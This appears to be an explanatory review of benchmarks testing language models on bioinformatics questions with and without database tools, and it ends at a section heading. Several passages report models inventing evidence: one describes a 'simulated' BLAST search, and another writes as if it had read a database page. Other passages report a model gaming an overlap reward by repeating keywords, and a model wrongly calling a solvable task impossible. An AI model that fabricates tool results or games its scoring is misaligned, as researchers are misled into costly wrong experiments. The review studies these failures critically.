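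A low hallucination rate does not imply many right answers, because the hallucination rate is a share of the questions the model understood, while accuracy is a share of all questions. When asked for the DNA at given coordinates, GeneGPT with the short prompt understood 74% of the questions and answered 70% of all questions correctly. At most 4 of every 74 understood questions, about 5%, could have ended in a hallucination, but the user still got no correct answer to 30% of all questions.

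The overall score also subtracts one point for a wholly wrong answer, while an admission of incapacity or a misunderstood question scores zero. By the rule that Kalai and colleagues give for such penalties, guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A model that picks one of 24 human chromosomes at random would average about −0.92 per question. The penalty does not discourage guessing on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a gene codes for a protein, because random guesses on them average zero.

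SeqSnap had the highest overall score, followed by GPT-4o with web access and GeneGPT.

### What each kind of access added

The ranking does not show the large differences between tasks. The table combines results from Shang and colleagues with the scores that Abdelsalam and colleagues list for SeqSnap.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with web access | SeqSnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene symbol for an Ensembl identifier | 99% wrong | 99% right | 0% right |
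| Official symbol for a gene's other name | Many errors | Far fewer errors | 26% right |
| Chromosome of a gene | Many errors | Far fewer errors | 36% right |
| Chromosome of a SNP | Almost all wrong | Little change | 100% right |
| Chromosome of human DNA | Near zero, or declined | Near zero, or declined | 92% right |
| Species that DNA comes from | Near zero, or declined | Near zero, or declined | 85% right |
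| DNA at given coordinates | Unable | Unable | 100% right |

Web search and NCBI tools helped with almost entirely different questions. Web search made GPT-4o reliable on gene identifiers, and SeqSnap, which uses NCBI tools, made it reliable on SNPs, but each barely changed the results on the other type of question.

GeneGPT was the only other system that could align DNA. With the full prompt it scored 91% on human DNA and 84% across species, one point below SeqSnap on each. Each task had 100 questions, so a one-point gap is a single question and too small to show a real difference. GPT-4o is a much stronger model than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it added little here because BLAST does the alignment.

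GeneGPT's 91% is also a smaller improvement on its original 0.44 than it seems, because the new version requires only the chromosome, which GeneGPT had already identified correctly about 86% of the time. Neither SeqSnap's 92% nor GeneGPT's 91% shows that a system can give a correct position.

The web search results also need caution. The two GPT-4o runs differ in more than search, because one used the API and the other used the ChatGPT website, which can add its own instructions and tools. GPT-4o could also have found an answer key online. When Hong and Trejo Banos tested models without tools, they told them not to search the web because the GeneGPT code repository contains the questions and answers. But if GPT-4o had copied from an answer key, its SNP scores should have risen too, and they hardly changed.

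### Why a search engine cannot find a DNA sequence

A search engine looks up words in an index of pages it has already collected. An Ensembl identifier works well as a search term because it is unique and appears next to the gene's symbol on many pages. GPT-4o only has to find one of those pages and copy the symbol.

Shang and colleagues suggest that this failure occurs with SNPs because many are rare variants that hardly any web pages discuss. NCBI's SNP database still has records for them, and a program can retrieve a record directly by sending the database the SNP's number.

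The problem is worse for raw DNA. The test sequences are 100 to 150 letters long and start at random points in the genome. A human genome has about 3.2 billion letters, so there are roughly 160 billion possible test sequences, and almost none of them appear as text on a web page. When Chen and colleagues added Google search to OpenBioLLM, even a search for the full sequence returned little of use. BLAST compares the query with the genome itself, so it doesn't need a web page about the sequence.

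Models can also access the genome by writing a program, and two of the new tasks test this. By Abdelsalam and colleagues' figures, SeqSnap scored 19% on programs that align human DNA and 55% on programs that identify a species. These scores include programs that ran but gave no exact match. Many models misused genomics libraries or called functions that do not exist. An invented function is still a hallucination, but it is easier to notice than an invented gene identifier because calling it normally stops the program with an error.

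Models do better with more familiar code. In January 2025, Forero (2026), in *Multiple Confabulations Found in Bioinformatics Tasks*, asked six free chatbots for a script that draws a volcano plot, a common chart of differences in gene activity. All six scripts worked on the first attempt. The same chatbots averaged 5% when converting human gene symbols to Ensembl identifiers.

### Where having tools made no difference

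SeqSnap's 0% on gene name conversion is the oddest result in the study, because the original GeneGPT answered all of these questions correctly using E-utilities. Shang and colleagues report a high hallucination rate for SeqSnap on this task without explaining it, but their description of the software suggests a cause.

SeqSnap first has GPT-4o sort the question into a category. It then sends sequences to BLAST, questions about SNPs to the SNP database, and coordinates to the E-utilities command that fetches DNA. The description includes no route for gene names. If there is none, GPT-4o would have to answer from memory, and it gets 99% of gene name conversions wrong that way. A second version of SeqSnap, which runs inside ChatGPT, performed about the same on gene names.

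The other scores fit this explanation. SeqSnap averages 95% on the five tasks with a described route and 39% on the other eleven. A user who knows that SeqSnap is connected to NCBI would reasonably trust a gene identifier it gives, and could not tell from the answer alone that the identifier did not come from a database.

GeneGPT scored 0% on translating DNA into protein, for a similar reason. Its prompt covers only lookups and BLAST, so the model had to do the translation itself. Translation needs no database, and a few lines of code can do it using a fixed table that matches each group of three letters to an amino acid or "stop". An answer counts as correct only if the whole protein is right. For a protein as long as p53, with 393 amino acids, a model that gets each one right 99% of the time would produce a perfect sequence in only about 2% of attempts. It would need 99.97% accuracy per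 amino acid to succeed nine times in ten.

GeneGPT's results also varied between versions. Abedini and colleagues report that the original GPT-3.5 Turbo version scored 100% on gene name conversion. In the 2025 tests, also on GPT-3.5 Turbo, neither the full prompt nor the short one reached high accuracy. The full prompt led to many hallucinations. The short prompt led to few, so most of its failures must have been misunderstood questions or outputs stating that it could not answer. On fetching DNA by its coordinates, the short prompt scored 70% and the full one 35%. Shang and colleagues attribute the variation to the instability of GPT-3.5 Turbo. A user could not have predicted which prompt would suit which task.

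Adding the missing tool can fix such gaps, but not always. GeneGenie, which Abdelsalam and colleagues tested on the same 16 tasks, has tools for several questions that SeqSnap seems to have answered from memory. These are its scores with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Task | SeqSnap | GeneGenie | What GeneGenie could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA to protein | 11% | 99% | A translation function |
| Gene symbol for an Ensembl identifier | 0% | 98% | Gene database search |
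| Official symbol for a gene's other name | 26% | 67% | Gene database search, list of official names |
| Process that a group of genes shares | 12% | 61% | Pathway analysis program |
| Chromosome of a gene | 36% | 36% | Gene database search, list of official names |
| Whether a protein activates or represses a gene | 58% | 46% | Lookup of regulatory relationships |
| Gene names mentioned in a sentence | 83% | 71% | Checks against databases |
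| Whether a gene codes for protein | 69% | 3% | Gene database search |

SeqSnap's figures include partly correct answers and GeneGenie's do not, and the underlying models differ, so small gaps between their scores mean little, but large ones are clear enough. Translation errors almost disappear when a program does the translation, and all six models tested with GeneGenie scored above 99%. A dedicated lookup tool did no better than chance at identifying whether a protein activates or represses a gene.

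Extracting gene names from a sentence is a reading task, so a database is of limited use. GeneGenie relies heavily on database checks for this task and rejects real names that the databases do not list in the form used in the sentence. On gene alias questions, it sometimes answered with the name given in the question even though its tools had retrieved the official symbol.

### Admitting that the model cannot answer

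A model can also avoid false answers by declining to answer, but it needs a source of correct answers to be useful. GPT-4o alone scored about −0.98 on gene name conversion with the penalty applied. Declining every question would have raised that score to zero, while web access raised it to about 0.98.

Shang and colleagues argue that a model's admission that it doesn't know matters especially in research, because it prompts the user to look elsewhere. A user who receives a false answer has no such warning, and a laboratory may spend money on experiments with the wrong gene.

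The models often admitted ignorance on the two DNA alignment tasks, where they hallucinated little, but rarely on gene name conversion, where they hallucinated a lot. One plausible reason is that a DNA sequence obviously calls for a search, while converting a gene name looks like a factual question that a model should be able to answer from its training data.

The way a model declines to answer also matters. Gemini Advanced replied to one species question that "determining the exact organism from this short DNA sequence alone is not possible". It was right not to guess, but the statement is misleading because SeqSnap identified the species in 85% of such cases. A user who believed it might give up, so a more useful reply would have suggested running BLAST.

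The measure also does not show whether a model was right to decline. A model that declined every question would have a perfect record on hallucination. Declining was clearly right for DNA alignment, where the models without tools got almost nothing right, but a model that declined to name the chromosome of a well-known gene could have answered correctly. Some tests give no credit for caution. Forero lists Llama's reply "Not found" for the gene SPNS3 as a confabulation, along with a nonexistent identifier from ChatGPT and one from Gemini that belongs to another gene.

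A system that uses tools can also be instructed to admit when it lacks information. Chen and colleagues instruct the part of OpenBioLLM that writes the answer to acknowledge when the retrieved information is incomplete. A similar rule would fit naturally in SeqSnap's sorting step. If a question matches no route, the software could report that it has no source for the answer. Neither study measured how much such a rule would help.

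### Newer models on the same questions

Abdelsalam and colleagues tested six models, including two from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best score rose from 15.8% without tools to 72.4% with GeneGenie, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit of the tools. Only exact matches with the answer key counted, and GeneGenie's prompt specifies the answer format, including how to write coordinates and that species should have their common names. The models without tools received only the question, so a correct answer inside a full sentence could count as wrong. Abdelsalam and colleagues also had two language models grade the quality of the answers from 0 to 10, a measure that depends less on format, and the tools still raised the average by more than four points.

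Hong and Trejo Banos found a similar gap on the nine older tasks. Despite a year of progress in the models, every model they questioned directly, without access to databases, scored below 39%, regardless of size. With Nano Bio-Agents, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 97.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 97.4%.

These models are no longer the newest, and developers now give agents much harder tasks. In a paper on its own benchmark, GeneBench, OpenAI describes GeneTuring as a test of knowledge retrieval and contrasts such tests with research, where an agent must judge what the data can support. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), agents carry out whole bioinformatics investigations. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led in early November 2026 with 81.1%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. Those scores do not measure how often the same models would invent a gene identifier when answering from memory.

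## BioTool: calls that run but ask the wrong question

GeneTuring grades final answers, so a wrong answer could come from a bad call, a misread result or no call at all. *BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) grades the call itself, using 7,040 questions that are each paired with a call that retrieves the answer. (This is a different group from the Gao and colleagues who built ToolUniverse.) The calls use 34 tools from NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt (the main public database of proteins), and each source accounts for about a third of the questions. The NCBI tools are BLAST and four E-utilities commands.

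The researchers set aside 1,408 pairs for testing and used the rest to fine-tune four small open models to write calls. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The large commercial models relied on instructions in the prompt instead.

### Questions written backwards from working calls

Finding the right call for a given question takes expertise, so the researchers started from the calls. They chose meaningful values, such as gene symbols and accession numbers, combined them at random into calls, and ran them. They dropped calls that failed, timed out or returned nothing, as well as BLAST searches without a significant match.

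OpenAI's o3 then used each call, its documentation and its output to write two questions that the output could answer, one broad and one more specific. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded questions if the output contained no relevant facts. Finally, people with at least college-level training in bioinformatics removed poor questions and corrected the wording of the others.

Every reference call in BioTool therefore runs and returns a result, so the test cannot show how a model handles an empty search. The questions also leave out details on purpose. The researchers told o3 to replace numerical thresholds with adjectives, so a model that reads "strong" has to guess the number in the reference call.

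Some reference calls fit their questions only loosely. One question asks for definitions of "the major severe immunodeficiency disorders". Its reference call searches UniProt for diseases with "immunodeficiency" and "severe" in their names, which would miss a severe disorder whose name lacks those words.

### Three scores for one call

The main measure, the BioTool score, compares the result of the model's call with the result of the reference call. A separate language model converts both results into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the score is the similarity between the lists. A failed call scores zero. The success rate is the share of calls with a similarity above zero, and the exact match rate is the share whose result is identical to the reference result.

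Subtracting the exact matches from the successful calls gives the share that ran but returned something different:

| Model | BioTool score | Call failed or returned nothing | Call ran, result differed | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4 | 35.6% | 60.9% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2 | 13.8% | 79.1% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 10.6% | 82.9% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B before fine-tuning | 63.1 | 26.7% | 69.7% | 3.6% |
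| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 93.6 | 2.2% | 55.4% | 42.4% |

Claude's calls ran 89.4% of the time, but only 6.5% retrieved exactly the reference result. The fine-tuned Qwen3 model, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 12 points higher than Claude. When trained on a tenth of the data, about 560 pairs, it already scored 86.3.

GPT-5.1 scored 15.5 on NCBI tools because 83% of its NCBI calls failed. The calls that ran returned results as close to the reference as Claude's, with an average similarity of about 0.93 for both. Gao, Zhang and colleagues also sorted the argument mistakes in failed calls. On 34.9% of all test questions, GPT-5.1 made a failed call that included an argument absent from the reference call. Since 35.6% of its calls failed overall, nearly every failed call included an extra argument.

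That pattern suggests that the failures came more from one recurring habit that BioTool's software rejected than from ignorance of NCBI's databases. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scored 48.0 on the same tools without fine-tuning, and its knowledge of them is unlikely to be three times as good as GPT-5.1's. An agent could read the error message, drop the extra argument and try again, but BioTool grades a single call.

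### Errors with a message and errors without one

One test question asks which pairs of variants in a short stretch of goat chromosome 29 are strongly linked in a population called NextGen. Two variants are linked when chromosomes that carry one tend to carry the other. Claude entered the species as "goat", and the call failed with the message that Ensembl had no internal name for "goat". The correct value is capra_hircus. The documentation of *get_ld_variants_by_window*, a function for querying Ensembl from the programming language R, gives the format as the scientific name in lower case, with an underscore for the space. Claude's guess was reasonable, because Ensembl accepts "human" in this field, and one of BioTool's reference calls to another Ensembl tool uses "chicken".

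This error is easy to repair, because the faulty value appears in the message. But Claude's call also lacked a threshold for linkage strength, and Ensembl's default is zero. With the species and population corrected, the call would have run and returned every pair in the region, including the weakly linked ones. The model would then have had to pick out the strong pairs itself.

A missing species can also go unnoticed. Gao, Zhang and colleagues give the example of a search for related genes that returns data for the wrong organism because the call did not specify one. Whether such a call fails depends on the software between the model and the database. In Ensembl's *GET homology/id/:species/:id*, the gene's species is part of the web address. But Glama's catalogue entry for *get_homology*, a tool that connects models to Ensembl, lists the species as optional, with "human" as the default.

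The researchers' example of a wrong value is blastp in place of tblastn. Both programs take a protein query, but blastp searches a protein database while tblastn searches a translated DNA database, according to NCBI's *1. Choose BLAST Program*. If a model switches to blastp but leaves core_nt as the database, the search should fail, because core_nt contains DNA. If it also switches to a protein database, the search runs and returns a different list of matches.

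That list may still be a good answer. One BioTool question asks which organisms have sequences most similar to a given protein fragment, and its reference call runs tblastn on core_nt. The question doesn't mention DNA, and many biologists would start with blastp. The two programs would find many of the same relatives, but tblastn can also find genes whose proteins nobody has recorded yet. So the same substitution can be an error or a sensible choice, depending on what the user wanted to know.

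E-utilities calls can also go wrong without an error message. By default, a search covers PubMed, NCBI's database of biomedical articles, and returns only the first 20 record numbers, according to NCBI's *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (2010). A model that omits the name of the gene database therefore gets article numbers. If it then requests gene records with those numbers, it may receive real records for unrelated genes. An unofficial *EUtilities Reference Guide* adds that the commands generally ignore inappropriate arguments. A model that invents an argument called "species" would then get results for all species and no warning. The argument errors in GeneGPT and the wrong filters that models apply when retrieving virus sequences are similar problems.

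Suppose a user asks which chromosome carries the mouse gene for p53. The model searches NCBI's gene database for "p53" without naming an organism, and the first record is the human gene, on chromosome 17. The model answers that the mouse gene is on chromosome 17 and cites the record number, but the mouse gene is on chromosome 11. The record is genuine and does list chromosome 17, so a user who checks it will notice the mistake only if they read the organism field. A wrong answer from memory has no matching record, so a user who looks for the source is more likely to catch the error.

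BioTool does not measure how often this happens. Its counts of missing, extra and wrong arguments cover only calls that failed:

| Model | Missing argument | Extra argument | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.0% | 34.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.8% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.6% |

The percentages are shares of all test questions, and one call can appear in several columns. Any silent errors are among the calls that ran but returned a different result. These calls make up 82.9% of Claude's total, but they also include harmless differences.

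### What the scores reward

The exact match rate penalizes many differences that would not matter to a user. The reference call for the immunodeficiency question requests only the definitions, sorted by record number. A call that also fetched the disease names would count as a miss, although it would give a more useful answer. On UniProt questions, all calls from the fine-tuned Qwen3 model ran, but only 9.3% matched the reference exactly.

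The similarity score has the opposite weakness. Records for the same gene in two species contain much of the same text, so a search in the wrong species can score well. Even GPT-5.1's successful calls averaged about 0.86.

The goat question shows how little either score reveals about a particular call. Gao, Zhang and colleagues present the fine-tuned model's call as the correct one. It has the right species and population, but it sets the threshold d_prime=0.8, whereas the reference call has r2=0.5. These are two measures of linkage. If the variants have frequencies p and q, and a share x of chromosomes carries both, then

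D = x − pq

D′ = D / (the largest D possible at these frequencies)

r² = D² / [p(1 − p) · q(1 − q)]

Suppose one variant is on 50% of chromosomes and another is on 5%, all of which also carry the first. Then D = 0.05 − 0.025 = 0.025, the largest value possible at these frequencies, so D′ is 1. But r² is only about 0.05, because most chromosomes with the common variant lack the rare one. The fine-tuned model's call would return this pair as strongly linked, and the reference call would leave it out.

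The question uses only the word "strong", so neither threshold is clearly right. The instructions for o3 gave d_prime=0.8 as their example of a value to describe as "strong linkage". The fine-tuned model probably learned the convention from questions written that way. Some of its lead in exact matches therefore comes from familiarity with how the researchers wrote the questions, which would not help with questions from other people.

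The test questions may also be too similar to the training questions. o3 wrote two questions for each call, and the paper's introduction gives the number of calls as 3,829. If that count is right, most calls have both of their questions among the 7,040 in the dataset. The researchers split the data at random. If they split it by question and not by call, nearly three quarters of the test questions would share their correct call with a training question. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of calls as 6,391, and with that count the share could be as low as 15%.

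A stricter test avoids this problem by keeping all questions about the same API function on one side of the split between training and test data, so the fine-tuned model is tested only on functions it has never seen. It scored 84.1 on this test, against 83.5 for GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, whereas it had led by 37 points in the main test. The fine-tuned model still had far more exact matches, 25.7% against 3.8%. GPT-5.1-Codex scored higher on the stricter test than on any of the three databases in the main test, so the stricter test almost certainly contains few of the NCBI questions that GPT-5.1-Codex handled badly. Fine-tuning clearly helps with familiar functions, but there is only weak evidence that it helps with new ones.

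### Comparing answers with and without tools

The researchers also tested whether better calls lead to better answers. GPT-5.1 answered all 1,408 test questions from memory, then with the output of the reference calls, and then with the output of the fine-tuned model's calls. Two people with college-level training in bioinformatics compared each tool-based answer with the one from memory.

| Judgement | With reference calls | With the fine-tuned model's calls |
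|---|---|---|
| Answer with tools better | 90.3% | 75.3% |
| Answer from memory better | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Both good | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Both bad | 3.3% | 11.2% |
| Preference for tools, with ties split evenly | 94.2% | 84.5% |

The paper also describes the first result as "88.4% higher normalized answer quality". That figure is the gap between 94.2% and 5.8%, so it doesn't mean the answers were 88.4% better.

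The comparison favours the tools because the researchers told the model that lacked them to give "the best plausible answer" and never to admit that it did not know, so it had to guess at details such as protein sequences. The experiment therefore cannot show how often GPT-5.1 would hallucinate if it were free to decline, and it might have declined some of the questions on which it lost.

Preference is also different from accuracy. The judges looked for informative answers that did what the question asked, and they were supposed to reject incorrect ones. But an answer about the wrong species can be specific and well written, so a judge has to check the call to notice the problem. The prompt for answers with tools also told the model to "Write the answer directly as if you already know the facts", so the answer gives readers little sign of which species, database or threshold the call specified.

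The "both bad" row is the best hint of how much harm comes from calls that run. The fine-tuned model's calls failed on only about 2% of questions, but both answers were bad on 11.2%, so on at least 9% of questions a call ran and the answer was still bad. Both answers were bad on only 3.3% of questions with the reference calls, so most of these cases probably come from the calls and not from how GPT-5.1 wrote up the results.

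### Whether a model notices a bad result

The commercial models in BioTool date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Other studies from 2026 address parts of the same problem, but mostly with models that are no newer.

A larger model may choose arguments well enough without fine-tuning. *CASCADE* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the effects of disturbing a gene, and tests it on 35 questions. When choosing which gene network to use, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters omitted the value five times and chose a wrong one three times. For example, it answered a general question about the gene MYC with a network from tumours. Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters made no such mistakes. But the test is small, and this agent has far fewer functions to choose from than the 124 in BioTool.

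An agent could also catch a silent error by noticing that the result looks wrong. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of this ability, observes that errors in a tool's input often produce an error message, while most failures of the tool itself are silent.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The test software interfered with one tool call per run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error message, but in 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs when the call had worked properly, so some of the apparent detections may have been false alarms.

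Kraishan also told two of the models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They detected 60.6% of wrong values without the instruction and 59.6% with it. In each of three model families, the version that reasons at length before answering noticed fewer problems than the standard version, although the difference was not statistically significant in every family.

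Silent errors caused by bad arguments may be even harder to notice than those Kraishan's software created by altering correct results. Those alterations could leave contradictions, such as a fuel level higher than the tank's capacity. A search in the wrong species returns a genuine, self-consistent record, so the model has to compare the record with the user's question to catch the error. Software could help by comparing the organism in the record with the one in the question, or by printing the call's arguments next to the answer.

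Correct arguments do not guarantee a complete result either. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, use "silent failure" more broadly, to include calls that succeed but return incomplete or ambiguous information with no warning. They examined 15 biological databases through ToolUniverse and confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases. They chose cases where the documentation suggested a problem, so this is not a typical failure rate.

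Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the databases' APIs and 25 in the software that connects ToolUniverse to them. For example, ClinVar, NCBI's database of genetic variants and disease, combines laboratories' reports into an overall classification for each variant. Its API returns a field showing which reports count towards that classification, but ToolUniverse's ClinVar tool drops it, so an agent cannot tell which reports support the classification even when its call is correct. Singh and colleagues found that the agent usually told the user when a database was unavailable, but often did not mention that results might be cut short.

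## Protein function and structure: reasoning from tool output instead of the raw sequence

In most of the tests so far, a correct tool call returns the answer itself, such as a chromosome or a gene symbol. Questions about what a protein does are often harder. BLAST can list a protein's relatives, and other programs can find known building blocks in it, but the user or language model still has to infer the protein's function from that evidence.

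### How a model reads a protein sequence

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens before a language model processes it. A general model's tokens are letter combinations that are common in ordinary text, so many English tokens are words or meaningful parts of words. In a protein sequence, the cuts have nothing to do with biology. For example, many proteins that bind ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, contain the pattern G, any four amino acids, then G, K and T. Because the four letters in the middle vary, the tokenizer can cut this pattern differently in each protein.

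Models built for biology handle sequences differently, but *Lost in Tokenization* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that their methods have problems too. Some models give each amino acid its own token and must learn from scratch which combinations matter. Others, such as Evolla, pass the sequence through a separate protein model and convert the result into a form that a language model can use. The researchers measured how well Evolla's internal representations grouped related proteins, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score fell from 0.945 after the protein model to 0.809 at the end of the language model, so some information was lost in between.

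An earlier version of the paper, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), includes an example of a model misreading a sequence. The protein is probably part of the tip of a fimbria, a hair-like structure that bacteria use to attach to surfaces. Given only the sequence, the model answered that the protein binds chitin. It cited four short patterns as evidence (DGDG, NGAN, TGS and QGN), but none of them occurs in the sequence. The model also dropped two letters when it quoted the beginning of the sequence.

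Tokenization is probably not the whole explanation, because models trained specifically on protein sequences can predict function from them fairly well. General models have had much less of that training.

### Raw sequence against tool-derived text

Zhuang and colleagues tested whether models do better with text from bioinformatics tools than with the sequence. Their test proteins were less than 30% identical to anything in Evolla's training data. The models answered questions about each protein's function, pathway (the chain of reactions it takes part in) and location in the cell. DeepSeek-V3 graded each answer from 0 to 100 against a reference answer taken directly from the protein's database entry.

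Each model answered from the sequence alone, from tool-derived text alone, and from both. To produce the text, a program called InterProScan looked for domains, the modules that recur in many proteins, and the software added their descriptions from the Pfam database. BLAST searched Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt, for relatives, and the software copied their Gene Ontology terms. If both searches found nothing useful, an AI model named ProTrek supplied a short description. These are the scores on function:

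| Model | Sequence only | Sequence and tool text | Tool text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolla | 40.2 | 57.5 | 65.8 |
| Intern-S1 | 20.6 | 74.2 | 76.2 |
| NatureLM | 3.6 | 42.3 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11.0 | 77.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.4 | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5 | 19.6 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 13.7 | 76.6 | 75.6 |

Replacing the sequence with tool-derived text raised every score by at least 25 points. Adding the raw sequence to this text lowered the scores of the three scientific models at the top of the table by between 2 and 8 points. Of the four general models, three did slightly better with the sequence and Gemini's score hardly changed, so the claim in the paper's abstract that adding the sequence "consistently degrades performance" holds only for the scientific models. For a general model that already has the tool output, the sequence seems to add little but does no clear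 harm.

Given only the sequence, the models did much better at predicting where a protein is found in the cell, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 74.7. A few locations, such as the cytoplasm, are very common, so a guess is often right.

Scores were much lower on a stricter test, which required the complete EC number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme catalyses. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an F1 score of 0.406 with tool-derived text, and CLEAN, a model trained to predict EC numbers from sequences, reached 0.408. An answer can therefore agree well with a database description and still be wrong about the exact reaction.

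### PFUA, an agent that chooses its protein tools

Zhuang and colleagues ran a fixed set of tools before the model saw the question. Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Interleaved Tool-Call Reasoning for Protein Function Understanding*, describe PFUA, an agent that decides which tools to call as it goes. PFUA runs on Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview and has four tools:

- a quick calculation of basic properties, such as length and the longest stretch of water-repelling amino acids
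- MMseqs2, a fast alternative to BLAST, which finds the closest match among 573,661 Swiss-Prot entries and returns its annotations
- a search for Pfam domains
- TMbed, which predicts which parts of a protein cross a cell membrane

Before each call, the agent has to state its hypotheses, what is still uncertain and what evidence it expects from the tool. After the call, it revises its hypotheses and decides whether it needs another tool.

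In one published example, the agent had to interpret conflicting tool output to identify a protein of 117 amino acids. The basic calculation suggested that it was not a membrane protein, but the closest Swiss-Prot match was a channel in the cell membrane, TMbed predicted two segments that cross the membrane, and the Pfam search found the same channel family with an E-value of 8 × 10^−39. The agent rejected the calculation's result and correctly identified the channel, which opens when the membrane stretches. It also dismissed several weak Pfam matches, the best of which had an E-value of 0.045.

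Fan and colleagues compared PFUA with BioMedGPT-R1, a biomedical model that reasons at length in text but has no tools. For the same protein, BioMedGPT-R1 wrote "First, I'm looking at the function section", as if it had a database page open, and described an unrelated type of channel. Qwen3-Max-Preview without tools also invented evidence. For a plant enzyme, it reported results from a "simulated" BLAST and Pfam search and concluded that the protein resembled HMGB1, a human protein that bends DNA. These are single examples, and the paper doesn't report how often the models invent evidence.

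The researchers tested PFUA on four sets of questions. It beat BioMedGPT-R1 by 98% on Mol-Instructions, which covers function, catalytic activity, domains and general descriptions; by 234% on UniProtQA, which is based on UniProt annotations; by 25% on PDB-QA, which is based on entries in the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of protein structures; and by 56% on CAFA, which concerns Gene Ontology terms. The paper's headline figure of 103% is the average of these four gains, and UniProtQA accounts for more than half of it. An older version of BioMedGPT without the long reasoning did far better than BioMedGPT-R1 on UniProtQA, and PFUA beat that version by only 3.4%.

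All these gains are relative changes in ROUGE-L recall:

ROUGE-L recall = (longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order) / (number of words in the reference)

The shared words don't have to be next to each other. If the reference has 20 words and the answer contains 10 of them in the right order, the score is 50%, even if the answer also has 200 other words and half of its statements are false. Fan and colleagues chose recall to avoid penalizing correct extra detail, but recall doesn't penalize hallucinated detail either.

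The PFUA experiments show how measuring overlap with reference answers can mislead. A small Qwen2.5 model, trained to reason about proteins without tools, was rewarded partly for this overlap and learned to collect partial rewards by repeating common keywords. It still scored 39.5% on Mol-Instructions, not far below PFUA's 46.2%.

The comparison between ways of using the tools is more informative. These are the average scores on Mol-Instructions:

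| Language model | No tools | Output of all tools added to the prompt | Model calls tools itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max-Preview (PFUA) | 12.0% | 26.0% | 46.2% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 17.0% | 21.9% | 35.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 17.5% | 17.7% | 37.0% |

All three models did much better when they called the tools themselves, although the prompts in the middle column included output from the same kinds of tool. Fan and colleagues conclude that choosing tools and updating hypotheses helps a model use the evidence. That is plausible, but the instructions also differed, and answers would also score higher if they were longer or quoted more of the database record.

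### How much is copied from a relative

In the channel example, the Swiss-Prot entry that MMseqs2 found was 100% identical to the test protein over its full length. Its description reads "Channel that opens in response to stretch forces in the membrane lipid bilayer", followed by a sentence about osmotic pressure. The reference answer is a standard opening followed by the same two sentences, so the agent had in effect looked up the answer.

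Fan and colleagues do not report how often this happened. They could have measured it by hiding close matches from the agent, or by scoring a simple program that prints the description of the best match. Without such a test, we cannot tell how much of PFUA's gain came from reasoning and how much from copying.

Zhuang and colleagues were more careful and took Gene Ontology terms from relatives, never from the test protein's own record. But DeepSeek-V3 averaged 84.0 over all three kinds of question when given only these terms, compared with 85.0 when given the full text. With only Pfam descriptions, it averaged 74.9. Most of the benefit therefore came from labels that a relative already had.

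Pfam descriptions can also contain the answer. The description for one test protein includes the phrase "essential for mitochondrial network organisation". The reference answer begins with the same words, apart from the spelling, and the model's answer scored 100.

Copying an existing record is often what the user needs, because a protein's Swiss-Prot record is a better source than a model's own deduction. But a high score on proteins already in Swiss-Prot is weak evidence of how well a model will do on proteins that nobody has described, where researchers most need help.

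### Proteins without an annotated relative

The 2025 version of the Zhuang paper includes a test that groups proteins by their similarity to Evolla's training data. Evolla scored 81.9 on the easiest group and about 30% less on the hardest, while the tool-based method's score hardly changed. But a protein can be new to Evolla and still have a well-described relative in Swiss-Prot, so the test does not show how well the tool-based method works when BLAST finds nothing.

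In a second test, Zhuang and colleagues sampled about 100 proteins for each year from 1995 to 2024. Their method did slightly worse on recent proteins, which they attribute to BLAST finding fewer well-studied relatives. On unpublished sequences from laboratory work, it correctly classified all 20 rhodopsins (light-sensitive proteins) and 36 of 37 PETases (enzymes that break down a common plastic). Both families are well known, so a domain search would probably recognize even these new sequences. The comparison with Evolla on these proteins is unusable because the numbers in the text contradict those in the charts.

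For a protein with no recognizable relative or domain, the method can use only ProTrek's description. DeepSeek-V3 scored 66.4 on the main test with ProTrek alone, but most of the proteins in that test had relatives, so the score could be much lower for proteins without any. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may do worse on such proteins. Neither study measured how often a model reported that the search had found no relative.

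Tool output can also miss the effects of small mutations. When Zhuang and colleagues changed two of a protein's several hundred amino acids, BLAST and InterProScan returned the same domains and Gene Ontology terms as before. A model given only this output cannot tell the two proteins apart, even if the change has disabled one of them. Comparing the two sequences would at least reveal the difference, so the software should keep them available for other tools.

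### When the database is wrong

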